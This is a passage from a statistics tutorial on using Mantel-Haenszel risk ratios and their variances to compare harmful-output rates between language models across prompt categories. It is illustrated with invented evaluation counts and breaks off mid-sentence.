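# Mantel-Haenszel Risk Ratios for Comparing Harmful-Output Rates Between Language Models

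## Harmful-output rates, prompt categories and the risk ratio

The Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio is a statistic from epidemiology that compares how often an event happens in two groups, based on comparisons within subgroups of similar members. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the method behind it in 1959 for studies of disease, where the groups might be smokers and non-smokers, the event lung cancer, and the subgroups age bands. The same arithmetic can be used to compare two language models, with their responses as the groups, a harmful output as the event, and kinds of prompt as the subgroups.

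Developers often describe a language model's safety by comparing it with another model. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, and Anthropic called the results of Claude Mythos 5.1 on its standard safety evaluations "mixed" against those of Claude Mythos 5. Some evaluators express the comparison as a ratio. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, divides the percentage of a system's responses that violate the benchmark's standard by the percentage for a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", above 0.5 but below 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". This ratio is a reasonable comparison when both systems have faced the same mixture of prompts, but it can be badly wrong when they have not. The Mantel-Haenszel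 risk ratio is one attempt to correct for differences in the mixture.

### From labelled responses to a 2×2 table

Evaluators write or collect prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model, and sort them into categories such as privacy, weapons or self-harm. They send prompts to the model under test and to a reference model, which is often the developer's previous release. A judge, either a person or another language model, then labels each response harmful or not harmful. Judges' mistakes can bias a comparison, but the definitions below treat the labels as correct.

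Each response is assigned the category of its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues list this among their benchmark's limitations, because a response to a prompt about defamation may contain no defamation but help with a nonviolent crime, and it is still counted under defamation. Sorting by prompt has a clear advantage for comparing two models, since the prompt exists before either model answers it and neither model's behaviour can move a response to another category. Sorting by the harm in the response would also leave harmless responses without a category. The categories are conventions, and they change. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the document on safety testing that accompanies a release, OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" into one evaluation because the two overlapped.

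For each category, which the subscript k identifies, the counts fit into what statisticians call a 2×2 table: two models by two outcomes.

| Category k | Harmful | Not harmful | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | a_k | n1k − a_k | n1k |
| Reference model | c_k | n0k − c_k | n0k |
| Both models | a_k + c_k | N_k − a_k − c_k | N_k = n1k + n0k |

The subscript 1 marks the model under test and 0 the reference model. A model's harmful-output rate is the share of its responses that the judge labelled harmful, either overall or within a category. Epidemiologists call such a share a risk, and from there come the names of the two usual comparisons:

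risk ratio in category k = (a_k / n1k) / (c_k / n0k)

risk difference in category k = a_k / n1k − c_k / n0k

In an invented example, the model under test is harmful in 160 of 800 responses to privacy prompts, and the reference model in 80 of 200. The rates are 20% and 40%, so the risk ratio is 0.5 and the risk difference is −20 percentage points. On weapons prompts, the counts are 4 of 200 and 32 of 800, or 2% and 4%. The ratio is again 0.5, but the difference is only −2 points. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical trials, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn that nobody can judge the importance of a risk ratio without knowing the baseline rate. Here, halving the rate prevents 20 harmful outputs per 100 responses on privacy prompts but only 2 on weapons prompts. The ratio suits a claim about the models ("half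 as likely to produce harm, whatever the subject"), while the difference is the better guide to how much harm switching models would avoid.

The risk ratio is undefined when the reference model produced no harmful output in a category, because the denominator is then zero. According to Higgins and colleagues, the usual correction is to add ½ to each cell of the table. The ratio also cannot exceed one divided by the reference model's rate, so if the reference model has a 40% rate, no model can score above 2.5.

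The risk ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Developers often publish the share of outputs that are safe, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 does with its main metric, "not_unsafe". In the invented data, the model under test is safe on 80% of privacy prompts and the reference on 60%, a ratio of 1.33. On weapons prompts the figures are 98% and 96%, a ratio of 1.02. These ratios differ even though the ratio for harmful outputs is 0.5 in both categories. The risk difference only changes sign when safe outputs are counted instead. Higgins and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, counting the less common outcome, which is the harmful one in both categories.

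### Confidence intervals and the log scale

An observed rate would change a little if the evaluators drew other prompts of the same kind or sampled the models' responses again. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of many repetitions of the evaluation. An older edition of the same handbook, from the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, distinguishes this random error from bias, which is an error in the same direction every time. Random error makes the results of repeated studies scatter even if they would be right on average, and small studies scatter more. The width of a confidence interval reflects only random error, not bias.

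For ratios, analysts work out the interval on the scale of logarithms, because the ordinary scale is lopsided: every possible reduction has to fit between 0 and 1, while increases run from 1 to infinity. A ratio of 0.5 and a ratio of 2 are a halving and a doubling and ought to cancel out, yet, as Higgins and colleagues point out, their average is 1.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69 and 0.69, which average to 0, the logarithm of 1. For a single category in which the two models answered separate prompts, the variance of the logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately

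1/a_k − 1/n1k + 1/c_k − 1/n0k

The standard error is the square root of the variance. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the log ratio, and exponentiating its endpoints gives the interval for the risk ratio. This interval is 0.40 to 0.62 for the privacy prompts, where the variance is 0.0125, and 0.18 to 1.40 for the weapons prompts, where the variance is 0.275. When harm is rare, the number of harmful outputs limits precision far more than the number of responses. Each category has a thousand responses in total, but the model under test produced only four harmful outputs on the weapons prompts, so the term 1/a_k contributes 0.25 of the 0.275.

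The weapons prompts alone therefore don't show whether the model under test is any better than the reference. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant category by category, it found statistically significant differences only in gore and disallowed sexual content. The inconclusive results in the other categories could mean that nothing changed, or that harmful-output rates all shifted slightly in the same direction, by too little to detect with the data in any one category. Pooling the categories can help distinguish these possibilities. Combining categories also has a practical use. Ghosh and colleagues report a single top-level grade because nontechnical users want to know whether to release or buy a system, and twelve separate hazard grades don't settle that.

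### Confounding by category mix

The easiest way to get one number is to ignore the categories, add up the counts and divide. This gives the crude risk ratio.

| Prompts | Model under test: harmful / responses | Rate | Reference model: harmful / responses | Rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 160 / 800 | 20% | 80 / 200 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Weapons | 4 / 200 | 2% | 32 / 800 | 4% | 0.50 |
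| All | 164 / 1,000 | 16.4% | 112 / 1,000 | 11.2% | 1.46 |

The model under test has half the reference's harmful-output rate in each category, but its overall rate is 46% higher because the two models have different category mixes. A model's category mix is the share of its prompts that falls in each category. Privacy prompts draw harmful output from both models about ten times as often as weapons prompts do, and they make up 80% of the prompts the model under test received but only 20% of those the reference received. A model's overall rate is the average of its category rates, weighted by its category mix. This gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4% for the model under test and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2% for the reference.

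The confidence interval does not reveal the problem. The formula above gives the crude ratio an interval of 1.17 to 1.83, which excludes both 1 and the value of 0.5 that holds in each category. Ten times as many prompts in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 1.46. On the AILuminate scale, a ratio of 1.46 is a "Good" close to "Fair", while 0.5 would be a "Very Good". The benchmark guards against this problem because Ghosh and colleagues had their suppliers spread the prompts evenly over the hazards, and systems that answer the same set have the same mix.

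Epidemiologists call the distortion confounding. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, define it by way of a question about something that did not happen, which here would be: what rate would the reference model have had on the prompts that the model under test received? If its rates within each category stayed the same, the answer is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 4% = 32.8%. The crude ratio then splits into two factors:

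16.4 / 11.2 = (16.4 / 32.8) × (32.8 / 11.2) = 0.50 × 2.93

The ratio of 0.50 compares the two models on the same mix of prompts. The ratio of 2.93 compares the reference model with itself on two different mixes, so it does not measure the model under test. Epidemiologists call this second ratio the confounding risk ratio. In this example, it is large enough to make a model with half the reference model's harmful-output rate appear to have a higher rate.

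Category can confound the comparison only if it affects how often a given model produces harmful output and the two models are tested on different mixes of categories. The first condition is easy to find in real data. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal" (2026)* examined HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests whose responses two model judges score, and counted an item as passed only when both judges gave full marks. The failure rate was 33% on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour, and 6% to 8% on the collection's "harmful refusal" datasets. Not every failure under so strict a rule is a harmful output, but the gap is wide enough that a model tested mostly on HarmBench would look several times worse than an identical model tested mostly on the easier sets.

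Comparing the models within each category removes the distortion if the prompts in that category are uniform, because a factor cannot confound a comparison in which it does not vary. Real categories are seldom uniform. HarmBench has 199 direct requests, 99 that embed the request in a longer scenario and 100 that ask for copyrighted text, and most of its subject categories contain both direct and embedded requests. If one model received more of the direct requests within a weapons category, some confounding could remain in that category. Finer categories would help up to a point, but Greenland and colleagues note that stratifying on enough factors leaves few strata with members of both groups to compare.

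The reversal in the table is an instance of Simpson's paradox, named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, although Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described it half a century earlier. A well-known real example comes from kidney stone treatment. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) reported success in 273 of 350 patients after open surgery and 289 of 350 after percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stone through a small puncture. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) breaks these results down by stone size and shows that open surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Open surgery had the lower overall rate because it was used for most of the large stones, which both treatments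 cleared less often.

Some statisticians reserve the term "Simpson's paradox" for outright reversals, while others use it whenever the combined figure differs from the subgroup figures. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics (2026)* uses it in the wider sense for language models. The paper examined whether training a model to be fairer on one attribute made it less fair on others. It found no sign of this when contexts were combined, but in ambiguous contexts fairness declined significantly for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. An average can hide such a decline even when a model answers the same questions before and after training, so the result is not in itself evidence of confounding. It does mean that an overall figure may be uninformative even when the mix of prompts is the same.

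### What a pooled ratio has to answer

In the invented example, 0.5 seems the obvious summary, because both categories have a risk ratio of 0.5 and the ratio of the overall rates would also be 0.5 on any mix of categories that the two models shared. If the category ratios had been 0.5 and 1.2, the pooled ratio would depend on the weight given to each category. The Mantel-Haenszel method sets these weights from the numbers of responses, so a reader could fairly ask which quantity the pooled ratio estimates and whether that quantity is of interest.

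*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* argues for weighting failure rates by how common each harm is in real use, since a 1% failure rate in a frequent category affects far more people than the same rate in a rare one. The paper says this reweighting preserves the ranking of models, but for overall rates that is certain only when one model does at least as well as the other in every category. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic (2025)*, which measured accuracy rather than harm, found that 29.5% of pairs of models swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. Which model in such a pair ranks higher overall depends on the mix of the two kinds of questions.

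A pooled ratio also needs a confidence interval that combines precise estimates, as for privacy, with imprecise ones, as for weapons, and remains valid when harmful outputs are few. Even a precise ratio may reflect how the evaluators sampled the models rather than the models themselves. OpenAI built the evaluation set in its GPT-5.6 system card around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing prompts because an older model handled them badly biases the comparison against that model in every category, so sorting the prompts into categories does not remove the bias.

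## The Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio and its variance

In 1954, William Cochran proposed a way to combine several 2×2 tables. Radhakrishna (1965), in *Combination of results from several 2 x 2 contingency tables*, summarises it as a weighted average of the differences between two treatments across the tables. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, arrived at a closely related method, apparently independently, since they do not cite Cochran's paper. According to Gail (1999), in *Some of Nathan Mantel's Contributions to Epidemiology*, Haenszel had long experience with studies of smoking and lung cancer and invited Mantel to help him write about how to analyse such studies.

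Those were case-control studies, in which investigators pick people who already have a disease and people who do not, and then ask both about their past. The design saves a great deal of work when the disease is rare. Mantel and Haenszel imagined a disease that strikes 10 people in 100,000, and ten times as many among the half of the population exposed to some factor. A study of 100 patients and 100 controls would very probably reveal the increase, while a study that followed 2,000 people forward in time would almost certainly miss it. But the investigators decide how many participants have the disease, so the share who have it is no longer a risk. What they can still estimate is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not, and in this report's notation the odds ratio in category k is

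[a_k / (n1k − a_k)] / [c_k / (n0k − c_k)]

Mantel and Haenszel pooled it over strata as

Σ[a_k (n0k − c_k) / N_k] / Σ[c_k (n1k − a_k) / N_k]

Mantel and Haenszel applied the formula to two types of lung cancer in women, comparing those who smoked more than a pack of cigarettes a day with those who had never smoked. The crude odds ratio was 7.1, and the odds ratio pooled over strata of age and occupation was 10.7.

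According to Gail, Mantel pointed out in 1963 that the procedures also work for cohort studies, which follow people forward in time and therefore observe risks. *A Note on the Mantel-Haenszel Estimators* (Noma and Nagashima, 2016) credits the risk ratio version to two 1981 papers, one by Nurminen and one by Tarone. The usual formula for its variance dates from 1985.

### Risk ratio or odds ratio

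A model evaluation resembles a cohort study. The evaluators choose the prompts, send them to the models and see what share of the responses is harmful, so they observe the rates directly and don't need to use an odds ratio in place of the risk ratio. In a case-control study, evaluators would gather harmful outputs from incident reports, add a sample of harmless ones, and check which model wrote each. That design could yield an odds ratio but not a harmful-output rate.

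When harm is rare, the choice between a risk ratio and an odds ratio hardly matters, because the odds of harm nearly equal the rate. Mantel and Haenszel relied on this approximation, which they took from Jerome Cornfield, to read their odds ratios as relative risks. It holds for some current evaluations. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), a judge labelled 1,535 of 41,944 prompt-response pairs harmful, under 4%. Two of the Gemma models in that collection had rates of 6.19% and 5.1%, which give a risk ratio of 1.21 and an odds ratio of 1.23.

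The risk ratio and the odds ratio differ widely when rates are high. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested several models on the same 300 prompts. In their baseline form, Mistral 7B complied harmfully with 91% of the prompts and Gemma 2 9B with 12%. The risk ratio is 91/12, or 7.6. The odds are 91 to 9 for Mistral and 12 to 88 for Gemma, so the odds ratio is 74. Reading the odds ratio as "74 times as likely to produce harm" would overstate the relative risk by a factor of about ten.

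Unlike the risk ratio, the odds ratio has no ceiling, and counting safe outputs instead of harmful ones gives exactly its reciprocal. But an odds ratio shared by every category need not equal the overall odds ratio, even when the two groups have identical category mixes, which matters for a report with many categories. Mantel and Haenszel noticed this and gave an extreme example with two subgroups of equal size. The two percentages being compared are 1 and 5 in one subgroup and 95 and 99 in the other, and the odds ratio is about 5 in each. Averaging the percentages over the subgroups gives 48 and 52, and an odds ratio of only about 1.2. A risk ratio shared by every category does equal the overall risk ratio, on any mix that the two models share. The risk ratio is the better measure for a reader who wants to know how much less often a model produces harm.

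### Deriving the estimator

Suppose that the true ratio of the two models' rates is the same number R in every category. This is the assumption of a common risk ratio. Apart from random error, the counts in each category then satisfy

a_k / n1k = R × c_k / n0k

Every category offers its own estimate of R, and the question is how to combine them. The Mantel-Haenszel method multiplies both sides by h_k = n1k n0k / N_k, which turns the condition into

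a_k n0k / N_k = R × c_k n1k / N_k

Adding up the categories and solving for R gives the estimator:

R_MH = Σ(a_k n0k / N_k) / Σ(c_k n1k / N_k)

Noma and Nagashima present the same step as an estimating equation, in which R_MH is the value of R that makes the sum of h_k × (a_k/n1k − R c_k/n0k) equal to zero. If all strata share the same risk ratio, each term averages zero over repetitions of the evaluation when R equals that ratio, so the errors tend to cancel as data accumulate.

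That would be true of any weights fixed in advance. The Mantel-Haenszel method uses h_k because it roughly tracks how much information a category provides about the difference between the models. If both models have the same rate p in a category, the variance of the difference between their observed rates is p(1 − p)(1/n1k + 1/n0k), and h_k is the reciprocal of (1/n1k + 1/n0k). Mantel and Haenszel treated this quantity as the amount of information in a stratum when they discussed how large a study should be. It is zero if either group is absent, and otherwise it is always less than the size of the smaller group. With 500 responses from each model, h_k is 250. If the evaluators keep 500 from the model under test and add more from the reference model, h_k can approach 500 but never reach it, so even a large archive of old reference responses can't quite double it.

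The estimator is also a weighted average of the category risk ratios. Since a_k n0k / N_k equals the risk ratio in category k multiplied by c_k n1k / N_k, the pooled ratio is

R_MH = Σ(w_k × risk ratio in category k) / Σ w_k, where w_k = c_k n1k / N_k

*Estimating risk ratio from any standard epidemiological design by doubling the cases* gives the same weights in its own notation. Each weight equals h_k times the reference model's observed rate, so a category gets more weight if it has more responses or if the reference model fails in it more often.

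This second form is useful for understanding the estimator but not for computing it, because it seems to require a risk ratio in every category, while the sums do not. If the model under test is harmful in 3 of 100 responses in a third category and the reference in none of 100, the risk ratio for that category is undefined. The category still adds 3 × 100 / 200 = 1.5 to the numerator and nothing to the denominator, with no need to add ½ to any cell. Leaving it out would discard evidence against the model under test precisely because the reference did so well. A category adds nothing to either sum if neither model produced harmful output in it or if only one model was tested on it. The pooled ratio is undefined only if the denominator is zero, meaning that the reference produced no harmful output in any category the models have in common.

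### The Greenland-Robins variance

Mantel and Haenszel gave no confidence interval for their pooled ratio. They thought the constant ratio that would justify a single figure "usually untenable", and saw no point in very laborious calculations for a summary with no clear claim to be the right one. The gap lasted a long time. Greenland and Robins (1985), in *Estimation of a common effect parameter from sparse follow-up data*, closed it for the risk ratio. These are the same Sander Greenland and James Robins who later wrote with Judea Pearl on confounding. Their estimator for the variance of ln R_MH, which Vanderbeek, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Binary Outcomes Using Stratification*, write out for use in clinical trials, is

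Σ[(m_k n1k n0k − a_k c_k N_k) / N_k²] / [Σ(a_k n0k / N_k) × Σ(c_k n1k / N_k)]

where m_k = a_k + c_k is the number of harmful outputs from both models in category k.

The formula looks arbitrary but follows from the estimating equation in a few steps. Call the error in category k

D_k = a_k n0k / N_k − R × c_k n1k / N_k

with R the true common ratio. The definition of R_MH then implies that R_MH − R is the sum of the D_k divided by Σ(c_k n1k / N_k). Dividing by R as well gives, approximately, the error in the logarithm. If the categories consist of separate responses, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, and what remains is to find the variance of each D_k.

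Let p1k and p0k be the true rates. The two models' counts are independent binomial numbers, and p1k = R p0k under the common ratio. With that substitution the algebra simplifies to

variance of D_k = R × (n1k n0k / N_k²) × (n1k p1k + n0k p0k − N_k p1k p0k)

The counts a_k and c_k estimate n1k p1k and n0k p0k. Substituting them into the variance of D_k gives R times (m_k n1k n0k − a_k c_k N_k) / N_k², and this fraction is the term summed in the numerator of the Greenland-Robins formula. The denominator comes from R² [Σ(c_k n1k / N_k)]². One factor of R cancels the R in the variance of D_k, and the other multiplies one of the two sums to give Σ(a_k n0k / N_k).

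Each term in the numerator is unbiased, even when its category has only one response from each model. The true variance involves the product p1k p0k, and because the models' responses are independent, a_k c_k has an average of exactly n1k n0k p1k p0k. The derivation also assumes that responses within a category are independent. Ten samples from a model on one prompt carry less information than one sample on each of ten prompts, and the formula doesn't account for this.

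An older approach gives a variance suited only to large categories. It treats the weights w_k as fixed and combines the variances of the separate log ratios, V_k = 1/a_k − 1/n1k + 1/c_k − 1/n0k:

Σ(w_k² V_k) / (Σ w_k)²

This fails when a category has no harmful output from one of the models. Vanderbeek and colleagues give a large-sample variance for randomised trials, but warn that it can perform poorly in finite samples with sparsely populated strata when observed rates are used in place of the true ones. The numerator of the Greenland-Robins formula can be rearranged as the sum of V_k × (a_k n0k / N_k) × (c_k n1k / N_k). The multiplication cancels the a_k and c_k in the denominators of V_k, so a zero count in one category does not cause division by zero.

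### The two-category example

The table applies these formulas to the invented evaluation with privacy and weapons prompts, where N_k is 1,000 in both categories.

| Category | a_k n0k / N_k | c_k n1k / N_k | (m_k n1k n0k − a_k c_k N_k) / N_k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 160 × 200 / 1,000 = 32.0 | 80 × 800 / 1,000 = 64.0 | 25.600 |
| Weapons | 4 × 800 / 1,000 = 3.2 | 32 × 200 / 1,000 = 6.4 | 5.632 |
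| Sum | 35.2 | 70.4 | 31.232 |

The last column for privacy is (240 × 800 × 200 − 160 × 80 × 1,000) / 1,000,000. The pooled risk ratio is 35.2 / 70.4 = 0.50, which equals the ratio in each category, whereas the crude ratio was 1.46. The variance of the pooled ratio's logarithm is 31.232 / (35.2 × 70.4) = 0.0126, so its standard error is 0.112. The 95% interval for the logarithm is −0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.112, or −0.913 to −0.473. Exponentiating these limits gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.62 for the risk ratio.

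Adding the third category from above, with 3 harmful outputs in 100 against none in 100, changes the ratio to 36.7 / 70.4 = 0.52 and the interval to 0.42–0.65. The large-category variance cannot be computed with this category included.

Pooling did not improve precision in the two-category example. The variance was 0.0125 for the privacy prompts alone and 0.0126 for the pooled estimate. The weapons prompts give a very noisy estimate of the ratio, yet they receive 9% of the weight (6.4 out of 70.4). Weights chosen purely for precision would give them about 4% and reduce the variance only slightly, to 0.0120. A second category as informative as privacy would have halved the variance, so the benefit of pooling depends on the other categories having a reasonable number of harmful outputs. The argument for accepting slightly inefficient weights depends on how the efficient weights perform when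 categories are small.

### Few large categories or many small ones

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as data accumulate. Noma and Nagashima describe two limits for stratified data. In the first, the number of categories stays fixed and the number of responses in each grows without bound. In the second, usually called the sparse-data limit, the number of categories grows while each stays small. AILuminate, with its twelve hazards, is closer to the first. An evaluation that sorts its prompts into hundreds of narrow topics, or treats each prompt as its own category, is closer to the second.

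In the first limit, the choice of method mainly affects precision. Inverse-variance pooling, which averages the log ratios with weights 1/V_k, converges to the true ratio. So does maximum likelihood, which finds the common ratio and the set of reference rates that together make the observed counts most probable. Greenland and Robins, who call inverse-variance pooling "weighted least squares", proved that in the sparse-data limit, with binomial counts, the Mantel-Haenszel risk ratio is still consistent while both of the other methods are biased. They also showed that variance estimators consistent in both limits can be derived for the Mantel-Haenszel estimators, and the formula above is the one for the risk ratio.

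An example shows how large the bias can get. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each its own category, and each model answers every prompt once. On each prompt, the reference model has a 40% chance of producing a harmful output and the model under test has a 20% chance, so the true risk ratio is 0.50. If the two models' outputs are independent, then on average both are harmful on 80 prompts, only the tested model's on 120, only the reference model's on 320, and neither on 480.

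The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is (80 + 120) / (80 + 320) = 0.50. *On hazard ratio estimators by proportional hazards models in matched-pair cohort studies* notes that the estimator always reduces to the crude risk ratio with matched pairs. The Greenland-Robins variance is 0.0055. The formula for a single table gives the same variance for 200 in 1,000 against 400 in 1,000, as it should, because the prompts in this example do not differ and did not need to be separated.

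Maximum likelihood has to estimate 1,000 reference rates, each from two responses, as well as R. For any R below one half, the best-fitting reference rate is 100% on every prompt where the reference model failed, 50% where only the model under test failed, and zero where neither did. With these rates, the likelihood is proportional to R²⁰⁰ (1 − R)³²⁰, which peaks at R = 200/520, or 0.38. More prompts do not help, because each one adds another unknown rate.

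Inverse-variance pooling errs in the other direction. An analyst cannot compute a ratio or variance for most of the prompts without first adding ½ to every cell. A prompt on which both models failed then has a ratio of 1 and five times the weight of a prompt on which only one failed. The pooled result is 0.82. The error arises because the weights depend on the same few counts as the ratios they average. The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this by multiplying each difference by h_k, which depends only on the numbers of responses.

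The bias is worst when each category has one response per model, and it shrinks as categories get larger. Sato (1992), in *On Inconsistency of the Common Rate Difference Estimators from Sparse Follow-up Data*, gives a more ordinary example, although it concerns differences between rates per person-year, not risk ratios. He reanalysed respiratory cancer deaths among Montana smelter workers with high and low exposure to arsenic, in 13 groups by age and period. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate of the excess was 5.90 deaths per 1,000 person-years and the maximum likelihood estimate was 5.94, but inverse-variance pooling gave 3.41. When he merged the 13 groups into 3, the inverse-variance estimate rose to 5.60 and the other two barely changed. Maximum likelihood also did fairly well in his numerical evaluations, so its inconsistency can matter little in practice. Inverse-variance pooling is the method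 to avoid when there are many categories with few harmful outputs in each.

Sato also cautions that the Mantel-Haenszel rate difference can be very inefficient with large strata, and he reports that Greenland and Robins suggested keeping it for sparse data. The example above shows a similar but small loss of efficiency for the risk ratio. An evaluator with a few large categories and many harmful outputs in each could reasonably prefer maximum likelihood. However, few evaluations of current models have that much data in every category, and anyone can check the Mantel-Haenszel ratio with a pocket calculator.

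### The variance that belongs to the odds ratio

A second formula with a confusingly similar name often appears beside the Mantel-Haenszel method. Robins, Breslow and Greenland published it in 1986 for the logarithm of the pooled odds ratio. Silcocks (2005), in *An easy approach to the Robins-Breslow-Greenland variance estimator*, derives it in much the same spirit as above. He starts from a large-stratum variance that Hauck had proposed in 1979, which fails if any cell is zero, and rearranges it until the zeros do no harm. The result also holds in both limits. With u_k = a_k (n0k − c_k) / N_k, v_k = c_k (n1k − a_k) / N_k and P_k = (a_k + n0k − c_k) / N_k, and with U and V for the sums of u_k and v_k, it is

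Σ(P_k u_k) / 2U² + Σ[P_k v_k + (1 − P_k) u_k] / 2UV + Σ[(1 − P_k) v_k] / 2V²

For a single category, this reduces to 1/a_k + 1/(n1k − a_k) + 1/c_k + 1/(n0k − c_k). The corresponding variance for a risk ratio replaces the reciprocals of the harmless counts, 1/(n1k − a_k) and 1/(n0k − c_k), with −1/n1k and −1/n0k. When harm is rare, all four of these terms are tiny and the two variances are nearly equal. On the privacy prompts, where harm is common, the first variance is 0.0286 and the risk ratio variance is 0.0125.

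In the two-category example, the pooled odds ratio is 0.39, its variance is 0.0268, and its interval runs from 0.28 to 0.53. An analyst who used that variance to compute the interval for the pooled risk ratio would report 0.36 to 0.69 instead of the correct 0.40 to 0.62. Because this interval is too wide, the analyst could miss a real difference between two models but would rarely report a false one.

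### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

The test that carries all three names asks only whether the data are compatible with no difference between the models in any category. If there were none, the m_k harmful outputs in category k would fall to the two models in proportion to their responses, and the model under test would be expected to have E_k = n1k m_k / N_k of them. The statistic of Mantel and Haenszel is

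(|Σ a_k − Σ E_k| − ½)² / Σ[n1k n0k m_k (N_k − m_k) / (N_k² (N_k − 1))]

which they compare with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Cochran's 1954 statistic is equivalent in large samples. In the example, the model under test had 164 harmful outputs where 199.2 were expected, and the statistic is 34.6, far beyond the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The shortfall of 35.2 is also the gap between the two sums in the risk ratio, 35.2 and 70.4, so the pooled ratio equals 1 exactly when observed and expected counts agree. Because the test adds up deviations before judging them, it remains valid with very small categories, and Silcocks notes that it does not need a common odds ratio. *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* (2026) interprets it, for randomised trials, as a test of the average difference in rates that uses a variance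 calculated as if there were no difference. Differences in opposite directions can therefore cancel, and a model that is much worse on weapons and much better on privacy may pass unnoticed. Nor is the statistic a size of effect, which is why *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) treats the Mantel-Haenszel test and the Mantel-Haenszel estimator of the risk difference as separate tools. With ten times as many prompts and the same rates, the statistic would rise from 34.6 to about 356, and the model under test would still have half the reference's harmful-output rate.

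## What the pooled ratio measures when the category ratios differ

A new model may improve on one kind of harm and get worse on another. The true risk ratio then differs between categories, which statisticians call heterogeneity. There is no common ratio for the Mantel-Haenszel method to estimate, but the formula still returns a number. In the invented example, suppose the model under test produces harmful output on 24 of its 200 weapons prompts instead of 4, and everything else stays the same.

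| Category | Model under test | Reference model | Risk ratio | h_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 160 / 800 = 20% | 80 / 200 = 40% | 0.50 | 160 |
| Weapons | 24 / 200 = 12% | 32 / 800 = 4% | 3.00 | 160 |

The model under test has half the reference's rate on privacy prompts and three times its rate on weapons prompts. The pooled ratio is (32.0 + 19.2) / (64.0 + 6.4) = 51.2 / 70.4, or 0.73, which describes neither category.

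### One mix for both models

Let p1k = a_k / n1k and p0k = c_k / n0k be the two models' rates in category k. The numerator of the pooled ratio adds up terms that can be rewritten as

a_k n0k / N_k = (n1k n0k / N_k) × (a_k / n1k) = h_k p1k

The same step turns c_k n1k / N_k in the denominator into h_k p0k, so

R_MH = Σ h_k p1k / Σ h_k p0k

Dividing both sums by Σ h_k leaves the ratio unchanged and turns each sum into a weighted average of one model's category rates, with weight h_k / Σ h_k on category k. This average is a standardised rate, the rate the model would have if the categories were mixed in those proportions. In the example, h_k is 160 in both categories, so the mix is half privacy and half weapons. The standardised rates are 16% for the model under test and 22% for the reference, so the pooled ratio is 16 / 22 = 0.73.

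This identity holds whether or not the category ratios agree. Both models' rates are averaged over the same mix of categories, so a difference between their own mixes can't confound the comparison. However, the shared mix doesn't reflect how much each category matters. *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* gives the weight h_k as N_k q_k (1 − q_k), where q_k would here be the share of responses in category k that come from the model under test. The weight therefore depends only on how large a category is and how evenly its responses are divided between the models.

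Suppose the evaluators had instead sent each model 100 privacy prompts and 900 weapons prompts, and every category rate had stayed the same. The weights h_k would be 50 and 450, the standardised rates 12.8% and 7.6%, and the pooled ratio 1.68. The 95% intervals, from a variance formula derived below, are 0.58 to 0.91 for the original design and 1.31 to 2.17 for the new one. Two teams using these designs could therefore publish statistically significant findings in opposite directions about the same pair of models. Collecting more responses in the same proportions would narrow both intervals without resolving the disagreement. With these rates, the pooled ratio is below 1 whenever privacy prompts make up more than two sevenths of those sent to each model.

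Changing only the reference model's sample sizes can change the pooled ratio. If the evaluators added 600 privacy responses from an archive of reference outputs, the reference's total would rise from 200 to 800. The weight for privacy would then rise from 160 to 400, and the pooled ratio would fall from 0.73 to 0.60, even if the reference's rate stayed at 40%.

The pooled ratio is also a weighted average of the category ratios, here 0.50 with 91% of the weight and 3.00 with 9%. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the distinction between these two readings to a 1934 paper by Yule, who called them a "ratio of averages" and an "average of ratios". The two are algebraically the same, but an average of ratios is misleading unless the ratios are reasonably similar. A ratio of averages can be useful even when the ratios are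 as far apart as 0.5 and 3, provided that somebody cares about the mix of categories used for the averages.

### Two models against one reference

AILuminate grades every system by its ratio to a reference system, and readers will naturally use such ratios to rank the systems against each other. With Mantel-Haenszel ratios, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose that a second model under test produces harmful output on 36 of 200 privacy prompts and 88 of 800 weapons prompts. Its rates of 18% and 11% are both lower than the first model's 20% and 12%. Against the same reference responses, its pooled ratio is

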